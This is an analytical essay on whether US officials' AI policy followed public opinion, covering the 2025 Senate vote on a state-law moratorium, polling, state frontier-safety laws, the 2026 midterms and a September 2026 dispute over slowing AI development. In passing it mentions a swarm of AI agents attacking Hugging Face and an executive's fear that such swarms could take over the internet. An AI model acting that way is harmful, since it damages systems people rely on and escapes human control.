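Democrats won back Congress, and some of their best results came in places where data centres had been a campaign issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that candidates who took a hard line against data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio".

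The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) states its conclusion in its headline. A Hart Research exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)).

Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reported from NBC's results that Democrats led on nearly every issue, so an advantage on any one of them proves little. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) offers the broader explanation that most voters appeared exhausted by Donald Trump.

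CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown. But nationally 87% of Democrats opposed one, so opponents would have leaned towards the Democrat even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Data centres could have decided a five-point race only if more than 2.5% of voters switched from Husted to Brown because of them, or if twice that many turned out for Brown who would otherwise have stayed at home. Either is possible, but an exit poll that shows how opponents voted can't establish it.

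A POLITICO poll about hypothetical candidates found that 47% would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data centre, while 36% said the same of a Republican. Direct questions like this probably exaggerate the issue's effect on votes, as TrueDot's experiment showed. Many voters also lacked the information to act on such a preference, since 46% did not know where their own House candidate stood.

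The advertising doesn't show how much the issue mattered either. POLITICO counted 579 advertisements about data centres in battleground races. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. Yet Democrats who featured the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis posted on social media that Reason cites. Reason's writer thinks the issue mattered a great deal, and suggests that Democrats had little to gain by attacking data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Alternatively, candidates in harder races may have used the message more. A fair test would have to compare similar races with and without the advertisements.

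The same problem affects claims about political committees funded by AI companies and investors. A committee can back likely winners, so a high success rate would not show that its money changed a result. Its money may also have had some effect in races its candidates lost. The claims about Ohio, Texas and Georgia are about where to put data centres and who pays for the electricity, not about a candidate's position on testing frontier models.

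### When concern gained weight

Concern about AI may have been widespread but a low priority in 2024 and 2025, then become a higher priority in the second half of 2026. Navigator's polls offer a rough check on the later change. In December 2025, 60% wanted more regulation of AI and 7% put AI among their top five issues, so at most 12% of those who wanted more regulation ranked AI that high. By October 2026 the figures were 66% and 21%, which raises that maximum to 32%. The group that might press officials about regulation probably grew much more than overall support for it.

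The evidence is thinner for the earlier period. Responses to Gallup's open-ended question make it very unlikely that AI was a leading issue in early 2024, but 5% or 15% of respondents might have chosen it then from a list like Navigator's. AI may therefore have lost some importance after the alarm of 2023 and later regained it, though no poll here shows such a fall.

The size of the recent gain is uncertain too. It coincided with a campaign full of advertisements about data centres and with September's warnings about rogue AI agents. Some people who picked "AI" from Navigator's list may have been thinking of their electric bills. If so, the 21% overstates how many prioritised the risks that safety rules address. All four of Navigator's readings also came before the election, so they can't show whether AI remained as high a priority after the campaign.

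## What does the Senate's 99–1 vote show about public opinion?

The Senate's 99–1 vote on 1 July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws matched what most voters told pollsters, but it is weak evidence that senators were following public opinion. Few voters had probably heard much about the moratorium, while governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups lobbied hard against it. The margin also overstates the opposition among senators, because the moratorium's sponsor voted to remove it once he had lost.

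### From the House to the Senate floor

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's large tax and spending bill. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* quotes a provision that barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Congress often preempts, or overrides, state rules by replacing them with a federal one, but this moratorium did not include a federal replacement.

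Senators were using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill, but the Byrd Rule restricts provisions in such bills that mainly concern something other than the budget. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, senators led by Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore replaced the ban with a requirement that states pause enforcement of their AI laws to qualify for additional broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, let this version stay in the bill.

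Accounts differ on how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said revised wording put $42 billion at risk, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

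Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. On 29 June she and Cruz released a compromise, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full. The pause would last five years and still bind only states that took the money. It exempted general laws on subjects such as child online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company could have used that phrase to contest almost any of the exempted laws.

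The next day, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, urged senators to reject the compromise. Blackburn abandoned it that night, telling the news site MeriTalk that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

The Senate voted on amendments through the night. A log by the Senate Press Gallery (2025) shows that Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. He said Trump had called the compromise a terrific agreement, complained that the other side had backed out, and withdrew the compromise. He then suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment, which deleted the whole moratorium, by voice vote. A voice vote leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead. Voting began at 4:09, and by 4:24 the amendment had passed 99–1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina,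 voted against it.

### What voters told pollsters

Two polls covered the moratorium before the vote, and its opponents paid for both. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that the polling company Echelon Insights asked 1,022 voters about including the ten-year ban in the budget bill. The interviews took place on 20–22 May, ending on the day the House passed the bill.

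The second poll has simpler wording. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a YouGov survey on 18 June of 763 people who voted in 2024. It asked whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", without giving arguments or mentioning Trump or his bill. The institute is a think tank on marriage and family life, and some of its scholars had criticised the moratorium. It polled voters again in November, when Republicans were trying to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and Public Citizen reports those results.

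| Poll | Oppose | Support | Neither | Opposed among Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | 59% | 25% | 16% | 50% |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | 55% | 18% | 27% | 44% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 57% | 19% | 24% | 43% |

Among voters who took a side, 70% were opposed in May and 75% in both June and November. The May and June polls differ too much in wording and sample to be evidence that opposition grew in the weeks before the vote.

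Republicans were less opposed to the moratorium than Democrats, but in May they still opposed it by 50% to 31%. In June, 65% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters opposed it. The Institute for Family Studies reports that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 20 points among Trump voters, so about a third of them must have been unsure.

Younger voters were the most opposed, at 70% of those aged 18 to 34 compared with 45% of those over 65. Even if each group had only 150 people and the design effect were 1.5, a gap of about 13 points would be statistically significant, and this one is 25 points. The usual pattern is the reverse, as polls by YouGov and Fox News in 2026 found older people more in favor of regulating AI. Many older voters may have had no view on which level of government should regulate it, but we can't tell from the published figures.

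Common Sense Media also had Echelon test some heavily slanted statements. Eighty-one percent agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", and 77% agreed that states should have the right to make laws about technology. Because of that slant, the 59% who opposed the provision itself is the better measure.

### The industry's opposite result

A third poll seems to contradict the other two. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, paid Morning Consult to survey 2,065 registered voters online on 3–4 June 2025. In the resulting *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71% preferred "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and 29% preferred to have 50 states set their own.

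Respondents had just answered two questions that primed them to give that answer. The first was how concerned they were that adversaries such as China could be winning the AI race, and the second was whether a single national standard was important so that America could set standards for the world. On the second question, 22% had no opinion, but the choice between national and state policy offered no such option, so many undecided voters were probably guessing.

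TechNet then asked nine more questions, nearly all about the disadvantages of separate state laws, and repeated the original question. Support for a single national policy rose only from 71% to 76%. The preference therefore doesn't seem to depend much on how many arguments respondents have heard, although they had heard some before they first answered.

The larger problem is that TechNet asked about replacing state policies with a national one, not about the moratorium, which included no national policy. A voter can consistently want a single set of national rules and object to removing the states' rules before Congress has written any. If TechNet's and Common Sense Media's samples both represented voters fairly, at least 30% of voters held both views. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an answer TechNet's question didn't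 allow.

Opposition to the moratorium may also reflect attitudes to Washington more than to AI. In the May poll, 53% of voters trusted state and local leaders more to regulate AI appropriately, and 15% trusted federal lawmakers more. Someone with no particular fear of AI could oppose the moratorium for that reason.

### How many people had heard of it?

No pollster seems to have published the share of Americans who knew about the moratorium, but it must have been small. In early June, 66% of adults had heard little or nothing about the budget bill as a whole, according to a Washington Post-Ipsos poll cited by Good Morning America.

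Public awareness of the bill was limited just before the Senate vote. Morning Consult's *The GOP's Big Beautiful Bill Act Is Almost Law* (2025) reports that 38% of 2,002 registered voters surveyed on 27–29 June had heard "a lot" about it. Only about a quarter had heard a lot about its plan to end taxes on tips, which Trump had promoted throughout his campaign, and 17% had heard a lot about higher costs for some Medicaid patients. It is unlikely that more people knew about the clause on state AI laws than about the plan for tips.

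Most respondents in the May and June polls were therefore probably reacting to the pollster's description. Their answers still mean something, because they opposed the moratorium by more than two to one in one poll and three to one in the other, while random answers would have split about evenly. But an opinion formed during a survey puts no pressure on a senator beforehand. At most, senators could guess how voters would react if an opponent told them about the moratorium.

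### Did senators follow the public?

Political scientists Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst wrote in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that, "whatever motivated lawmakers", their decision agreed with majority opinion. In the team's April 2025 poll, 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, as did 54% of Republicans.

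Political scientists call this kind of agreement congruence. Responsiveness is a stronger claim, since it requires policy to move in the same direction as opinion. The polls establish congruence fairly well but give little support to responsiveness, because the House had voted for the moratorium in May and nothing suggests that the public turned against it before the Senate voted in July.

The Senate was also willing to go against the polls that day. It passed the whole budget bill, with the vice president breaking a 50–50 tie, although Morning Consult had just found that voters opposed it by 50% to 36%. People opposed the moratorium by a wider margin, but far more people had heard of the bill.

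Pressure from state officials explains more of the vote. Seventeen Republican governors, about 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. She called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors", WPLN radio reported. Republican senators thus faced opposition from allies at home who had specific laws to defend. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their states' existing AI rules and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

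Blackburn's remarks before the vote fit this account. She regretted that the compromise had failed to protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, and mentioned House members who had raised concerns. She argued that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on new technology while the states had acted to protect children and entertainers. Neither she nor Cruz mentioned polls. Cruz blamed the collapse on "outside interests" and listed China, Governor Newsom of California and several left-wing groups among the opponents.

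A week later, Blackburn (2025) gave much the same reasons at greater length in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. Her main example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She also made the federalist argument that states can try different approaches and Congress can later choose the best. The National Conference of State Legislatures had likewise called the moratorium an overreach that "undermines cooperative federalism", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

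All these reasons could reflect public opinion indirectly. Governors and attorneys general answer to voters too, and child safety was an effective argument partly because nearly everyone cares about it. In the May poll, 93% of voters were concerned about children seeing sexualised AI content. But this influence is much less direct than if senators had changed course because their constituents opposed the moratorium.

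### Why 99?

The 99–1 margin was largely a result of procedure. Once Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, voting to keep the original moratorium would have annoyed its opponents without saving it. Even Cruz voted to strike it, so a vote to strike doesn't prove that a senator disliked the idea.

Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats. If all of them opposed the moratorium, Blackburn needed only three other Republicans for a majority. Fifty-one voted with her, and the roll call doesn't show which of them would have fought the moratorium and which joined once the outcome was clear. If Blackburn had accepted the voice vote, no count would have been recorded.

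Cruz also said that the five-year version "would have passed easily" a few hours earlier. He had reason to exaggerate, and Axios reported that the moratorium had struggled to find enough support to stay in the bill. But if he was even roughly right, the Senate would have adopted a five-year moratorium that night had one senator not changed her mind, and public opinion would have been the same.

The best evidence that voters did matter is Cruz's remark that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Senators evidently saw some danger in going on record. Either vote could have been risky, because the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had backed the moratorium and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The 99 senators who voted to remove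 the moratorium decided that disappointing the technology companies was safer than defending it.

Tillis, the one exception, had just announced that he would not run again. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky was also retiring, but he voted to strike, so not facing another election does not by itself explain Tillis's vote.

### What the vote left open

The amendment deleted one section of a budget bill. States remained free to pass and enforce AI laws, and the Senate adopted no federal safety rule. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws that stayed in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

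The vote also provides little evidence about public concern over the most serious AI risks. Eichen and colleagues found that 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, but neither Blackburn nor Cantwell mentioned that threat when explaining the result. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars. The moratorium would also have blocked state safety rules for frontier models, but the senators who led the fight against it were mostly defending other laws.

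Those senators did not reject preemption in principle either. Cantwell said the result would allow Congress to work on a national framework. Blackburn wanted states to keep their powers until Congress passed federal laws that overrode theirs, including her bill on children's online safety. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was already promising to try again and told reporters that "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end".

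### Preemption after the vote

The 99–1 vote does not seem to have reflected a firm judgement that voters would punish preemption. Republican leaders returned to the idea within five months, with Trump's support, and looked for a way to include it in the defense bill, even though opposition among Trump's own voters was almost the same as in June, at 43%, with 25% in favour. Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

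Not all Democratic leaders were eager to campaign against it. In early December 2025, Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, avoided taking a position and said the matter had not yet reached the leadership. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported his answer alongside a Demand Progress poll in which 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to block state AI laws, and 15% said they would be more likely to. Questions of this kind exaggerate how much an issue affects votes, as the experiment on data centres showed. Jeffries may simply have been keeping room to negotiate, but his answer suggests he didn't see the issue as an easy electoral win.

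Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened states that had them with the loss of some broadband money, much as Cruz's provision had. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so he also called for a bill that would, with an exception for laws on child safety. He had evidently conceded the most popular objection to the moratorium while keeping its main aim.

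In a Fox News poll that month, only about one voter in ten thought the president should regulate AI, according to Public Citizen. The question was about who should write the rules, not whether federal rules should override state ones.

The next serious proposal came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, unlike the moratorium, the draft would override only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years, and would leave in place laws on how people use or deploy them.

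The draft also contained federal safety rules requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Safety laws for frontier models in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", in the words of a document from Trahan's office. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards.

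This draft was much closer to the deal that Blackburn and Cantwell had left open, and two other Democrats joined Trahan in releasing it. AI safety groups still opposed the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" because he said states could no longer respond to new harms. His group had begun advertising against it in Massachusetts before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the federal rules were too weak to justify overriding the states.

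There is little evidence of what voters thought of this bargain. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which was urging Trahan to walk away from the negotiations, reported that 63% of the constituents it surveyed opposed her effort. The survey covered one fairly safe Democratic district and was done before anyone could read the draft. The earlier national polls didn't test the bargain either, since the moratorium came with no federal rules and TechNet's national policy came with no details. A useful poll would describe both halves of the bargain and ask whether voters would accept it.

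## Did officials' priorities part from public opinion?

Most Americans reject the positions that President Trump and the Republican leaders of the House took on AI safety rules. Several states, by contrast, passed safety laws for frontier models. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies also wanted federal rules and slower AI development, but Congress passed no safety law before the November elections.

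### Congruence and responsiveness

Congruence means that a policy agrees with majority opinion, and responsiveness means that policy moves in the same direction as opinion. Each can exist without the other. In comparisons between states, responsiveness means that a policy is more common where more people support it. Suppose every state adopts a rule once 65% of its residents support it, and not before. Policy is then responsive, because the states with the rule are the ones with the most support. But in states where support is between 50% and 65%, the majority wants the rule and doesn't get it.

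Federal policy on safety testing did not match majority opinion in 2025 or 2026. Large majorities supported mandatory testing in both years, but no federal law required it. Policy had been somewhat closer to opinion under Biden's order, which at least made companies report their test results.

It is harder to judge whether policy responded to public opinion. In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 58% in February 2023 to 72% in September 2024. Four months later, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so policy moved against opinion. But this is only one case, and Trump was reversing many of Biden's policies at once.

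Trump later reversed course slightly. In June 2026, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's order, he issued an order on voluntary model reviews, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Voluntary reviews are still well short of what most people told pollsters they wanted.

### How often policy follows majorities

Political scientists disagree about how much influence ordinary Americans have on policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the federal government then did. Changes that middle-income Americans favoured were more likely to happen, but this relationship almost vanished once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and the positions of organised interest groups. Even changes with 80% support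 happened only about 43% of the time, partly because the American system makes policy hard to change.

Support for mandatory safety testing of AI is at roughly that level. The lack of a federal testing law by the end of 2026 would therefore be unremarkable on any subject, and it is weak evidence that officials treated AI differently from other issues. Revoking Biden's order is better evidence of a choice, because it changed the existing policy. (It was also much easier than passing a law, since a president can revoke an order alone.)

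Critics think Gilens and Page understated the average voter's influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about nine in ten proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent side won only 53% of the time. With so few disagreements, it is difficult to tell whose views officials were following.

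Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 state policies in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). States were considerably more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that received more attention. State policies also differed more along party lines than voters' opinions did.

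### State safety laws

In September 2025 Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, days after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who released the June draft with Obernolte, Illinois then became the first state to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies.

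These laws count against the idea that American officials as a whole turned away from safety. They also brought state policy closer to what national majorities wanted. Illinois's audits came closest to the independent testing described in the poll questions. The states could act partly because the Senate had removed the moratorium from the budget bill.

It is less clear that the states were responding to a change in opinion. Newsom's position may have changed less than the two dates suggest, because SB 53 was a milder bill that relied mainly on disclosure. All three laws also came from states where Democrats held the governorship and the legislature. Voters' opinions alone would not explain that pattern, since 77% of Republicans nationally wanted more regulation of AI in March 2026. The pattern fits Lax and Phillips's finding that state policies are more partisan than the states' residents.

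### What surveys of elites can show

Surveys of experts and officials could show whether their priorities changed, but few exist, and none described here covers the whole period. Pew's 2024 comparison of AI experts with the public, by McClain and colleagues, found that 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. It also found that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

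The experts were far more optimistic than the public, but nearly as many of them worried about weak regulation (56% versus 58%). An official who shared their optimism would therefore have had no particular reason to drop safety rules. The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether the gap between experts and the public was growing. The experts were also conference authors and presenters, who don't make policy.

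Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Most supported government regulation of AI, and support among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two surveys. Public opinion moved in the same direction over that period. But the second survey took place before the policy retreat began, and local officials have little say over frontier models.

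Members of Congress and their staff matter more, but no public survey seems to have tracked their views on AI over time. The remaining evidence is their bills, votes and remarks. These are a less reliable guide to their private views, since a senator may support a bill to please a party leader or oppose one because of a single clause.

### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

Events in autumn 2026 provided a rough test of why federal officials had not acted. Voters were ranking AI higher than before, and several companies that would have to follow new rules were asking for them. If officials had been holding back because voters didn't care or the industry objected, their positions should have begun to shift.

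The dispute followed a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of agents running on OpenAI's models. In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

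Amodei wanted governments to help the leading companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the international agreements he proposed, starting with what he thought most feasible.

- Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
- They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
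- They could set a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.
- They could substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should be slower than it could be, though he said that "pacing" did not mean stopping. In that month's Quinnipiac poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop, so a large majority of the public already wanted at least as much as the executives were asking for.

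Some companies had changed their positions. Microsoft had treated the moratorium on state laws as a top priority in 2025, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, now welcomed "deliberate pacing", as Huamani reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would keep supporting state legislation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic gave it to six people from the nonprofit METR in October.

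The industry was still divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should make its own models safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train AI, said that "we don't need any new laws". The companies that did want rules also met some suspicion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, arguing that it would let a handful of powerful companies write the rules together.

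Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown on 14 September. He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But he also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. He seems to have objected to general rules and slower development, but not to using federal power against a particular company.

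In late September, two weeks after those posts, Labow found that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. The result does not show whether the dispute had reduced his support, because it is a single measurement and people often judge a president's handling of one issue by their overall opinion of him. But the result makes it hard to argue that he was following public opinion on AI.

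In the same poll, 23% trusted Democrats more than Republicans to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. The Democrats' two-point lead was not statistically significant, because the poll's published margin of error would require a lead of about four points. Voters who disliked Trump's position on AI didn't necessarily see the Democrats as the alternative.

### Why Congress did not act

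House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Trump that government should not force a slowdown. He said of the companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Few voters seem to share that confidence. Even among Republican voters, only 17% had chosen voluntary testing by companies in the Morning Consult poll that May.

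Other Republicans wanted legislation. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz was also involved. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek approval for his bill without a recorded vote (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Senate negotiators had another draft (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The table shows the main proposals.

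| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in summer 2026 | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Testing bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
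| House kill-switch bill | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a way to shut down powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Senate kill-switch bill | Kennedy (Republican) | Require a kill switch that companies control |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not yet introduced | Give AI companies a legal duty of care; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws |

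Four of the five proposals would put new duties on companies, and the fifth would create a federal testing programme, so their sponsors were at least trying to do what most people told pollsters they wanted. The sponsors disagreed about how strict the rules should be, who should enforce them and whether they should override state laws. Maria Cantwell, for example, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

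Hopes for the Senate talks rose and fell within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that a bipartisan bill was possible as early as the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described renewed disputes over how far the bill should go. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. In Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Cruz said that he was frustrated and that no committee could take up a bill until after the election.

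Congress's failure to pass a law in September is weak evidence that most members opposed one. The House was about to leave for six weeks, most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Trump's opposition made a compromise less useful to Republicans. Supporters of rules also had reason to hold out for a better bill if they expected Democrats to win in November.

### Democrats' plans after the election

After winning both chambers, Democrats said they would introduce bills requiring independent testing of advanced AI and clarifying when companies are liable for harm. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) called this a sharp shift from the Republican Congress, which had mostly promoted AI. By 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) had reported that the party saw rapid AI development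 as a reason to act.

The FRONTIER Act also became stricter. Trahan wrote on 1 December that the revised version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents. It would let the government order a company to fix a problem, or pause its models if the company failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately. She explained that safety and transparency rules like those in her original bill had once felt like the most a Republican Congress would accept. House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act.

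Elections can make policy responsive when voters replace officials, or when officials change position because they expect to be replaced. In November voters replaced officials, but mostly for reasons other than AI safety. Trahan argues that they backed AI rules, citing the local votes on data centres and the exit polls. Her reading goes further than the evidence, because most opponents of data centres were worried about electricity, water or their own neighbourhoods.

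Her revisions could still be a response to public opinion, because politicians act on what they believe voters want. They could also be a response to the cyberattack, the executives' warnings, or having more votes in Congress. All of these came within a few months, so the timing doesn't show which of them prompted the revisions.

The bills may not become law while Trump is president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. They could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year, or wait for a crisis. In the Reuters report that Claims Journal republished, Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, said a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition and legislation was more likely than people thought.

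### Did officials diverge from a worried public?

Trump's actions are the best evidence that officials' priorities diverged from public opinion. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI when general worry about AI was roughly steady and support for more regulation was rising. In September 2026 he dismissed the dangers of AI as a hoax, while most Americans thought it was developing too fast. An October Reuters poll, reported by Claims Journal, also found that most voters thought his administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

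Republicans became less worried about AI in daily life between 2023 and 2025, so Trump may have been closer to them than to the public as a whole. But Republican support for more regulation of AI rose between September 2024 and March 2026, so on policy he was moving away from many of his own voters too.

This explanation is weakest at accounting for differences among officials. Three state governments passed safety laws, the Senate removed the moratorium, and Republicans such as Hawley and Obernolte wrote their own safety bills. It is fair to say that the White House and Johnson diverged from public opinion, but not that officials in general did.

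### Did low salience leave officials free to choose?

Until the summer of 2026, few Americans ranked AI among their main concerns, so a politician could drop a safety rule without much fear of losing votes. The most telling evidence for this is that both parties paid attention to electricity prices, the AI issue that voters could see on their monthly bills. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). After the election, Chuck Schumer, who was expected to lead the Senate, named protection from higher energy bills among his priorities.

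Trump's behaviour that autumn is hard to reconcile with this account. The share of people who put AI among their top five issues nearly doubled between August and early October, but Trump became more hostile to safety rules. If he had ignored public opinion only because voters weren't paying attention, he should have become more careful as they began to. The period was short, though, and four-fifths of people still left AI off their lists, so he could reasonably have expected the issue to do him little political harm.

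Low salience also can't explain why officials moved in the direction they did, because it leaves a president as free to keep or tighten safety rules as to drop them. Biden presumably had much the same freedom in 2023.

### Did officials follow other things the public wants?

A government that puts growth and competition with China first can also claim to be serving the public. Most Americans told Gallup in 2025 that it was important for the country to lead in AI. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call promoting innovation very or extremely important, but differed more over competition with other countries.

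Trump gave these reasons himself, saying that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, also points to the booming stock market, the construction of data centres and chip factories, and technology executives competing for Trump's attention. Trump had some grounds for concern, since technology shares fell in September, when a slowdown looked possible, and again in November, after the Democrats' victory.

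When people had to choose between safety rules and faster development, a large majority chose safety rules. Strict rules still led, by a smaller margin, in questions that mentioned China. Public opinion differed even more from officials' priorities on data centres, because Trump presented them as a great economic benefit while most voters opposed having one in their own community.

The cost of safety rules is also uncertain. Trahan points out that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and the state is still home to many of the leading AI companies. But eleven months is too short to settle the matter, and a disclosure law burdens companies much less than a slowdown would. Still, officials could have kept modest testing rules while pursuing growth, as several of the Republican sponsors in Congress proposed.

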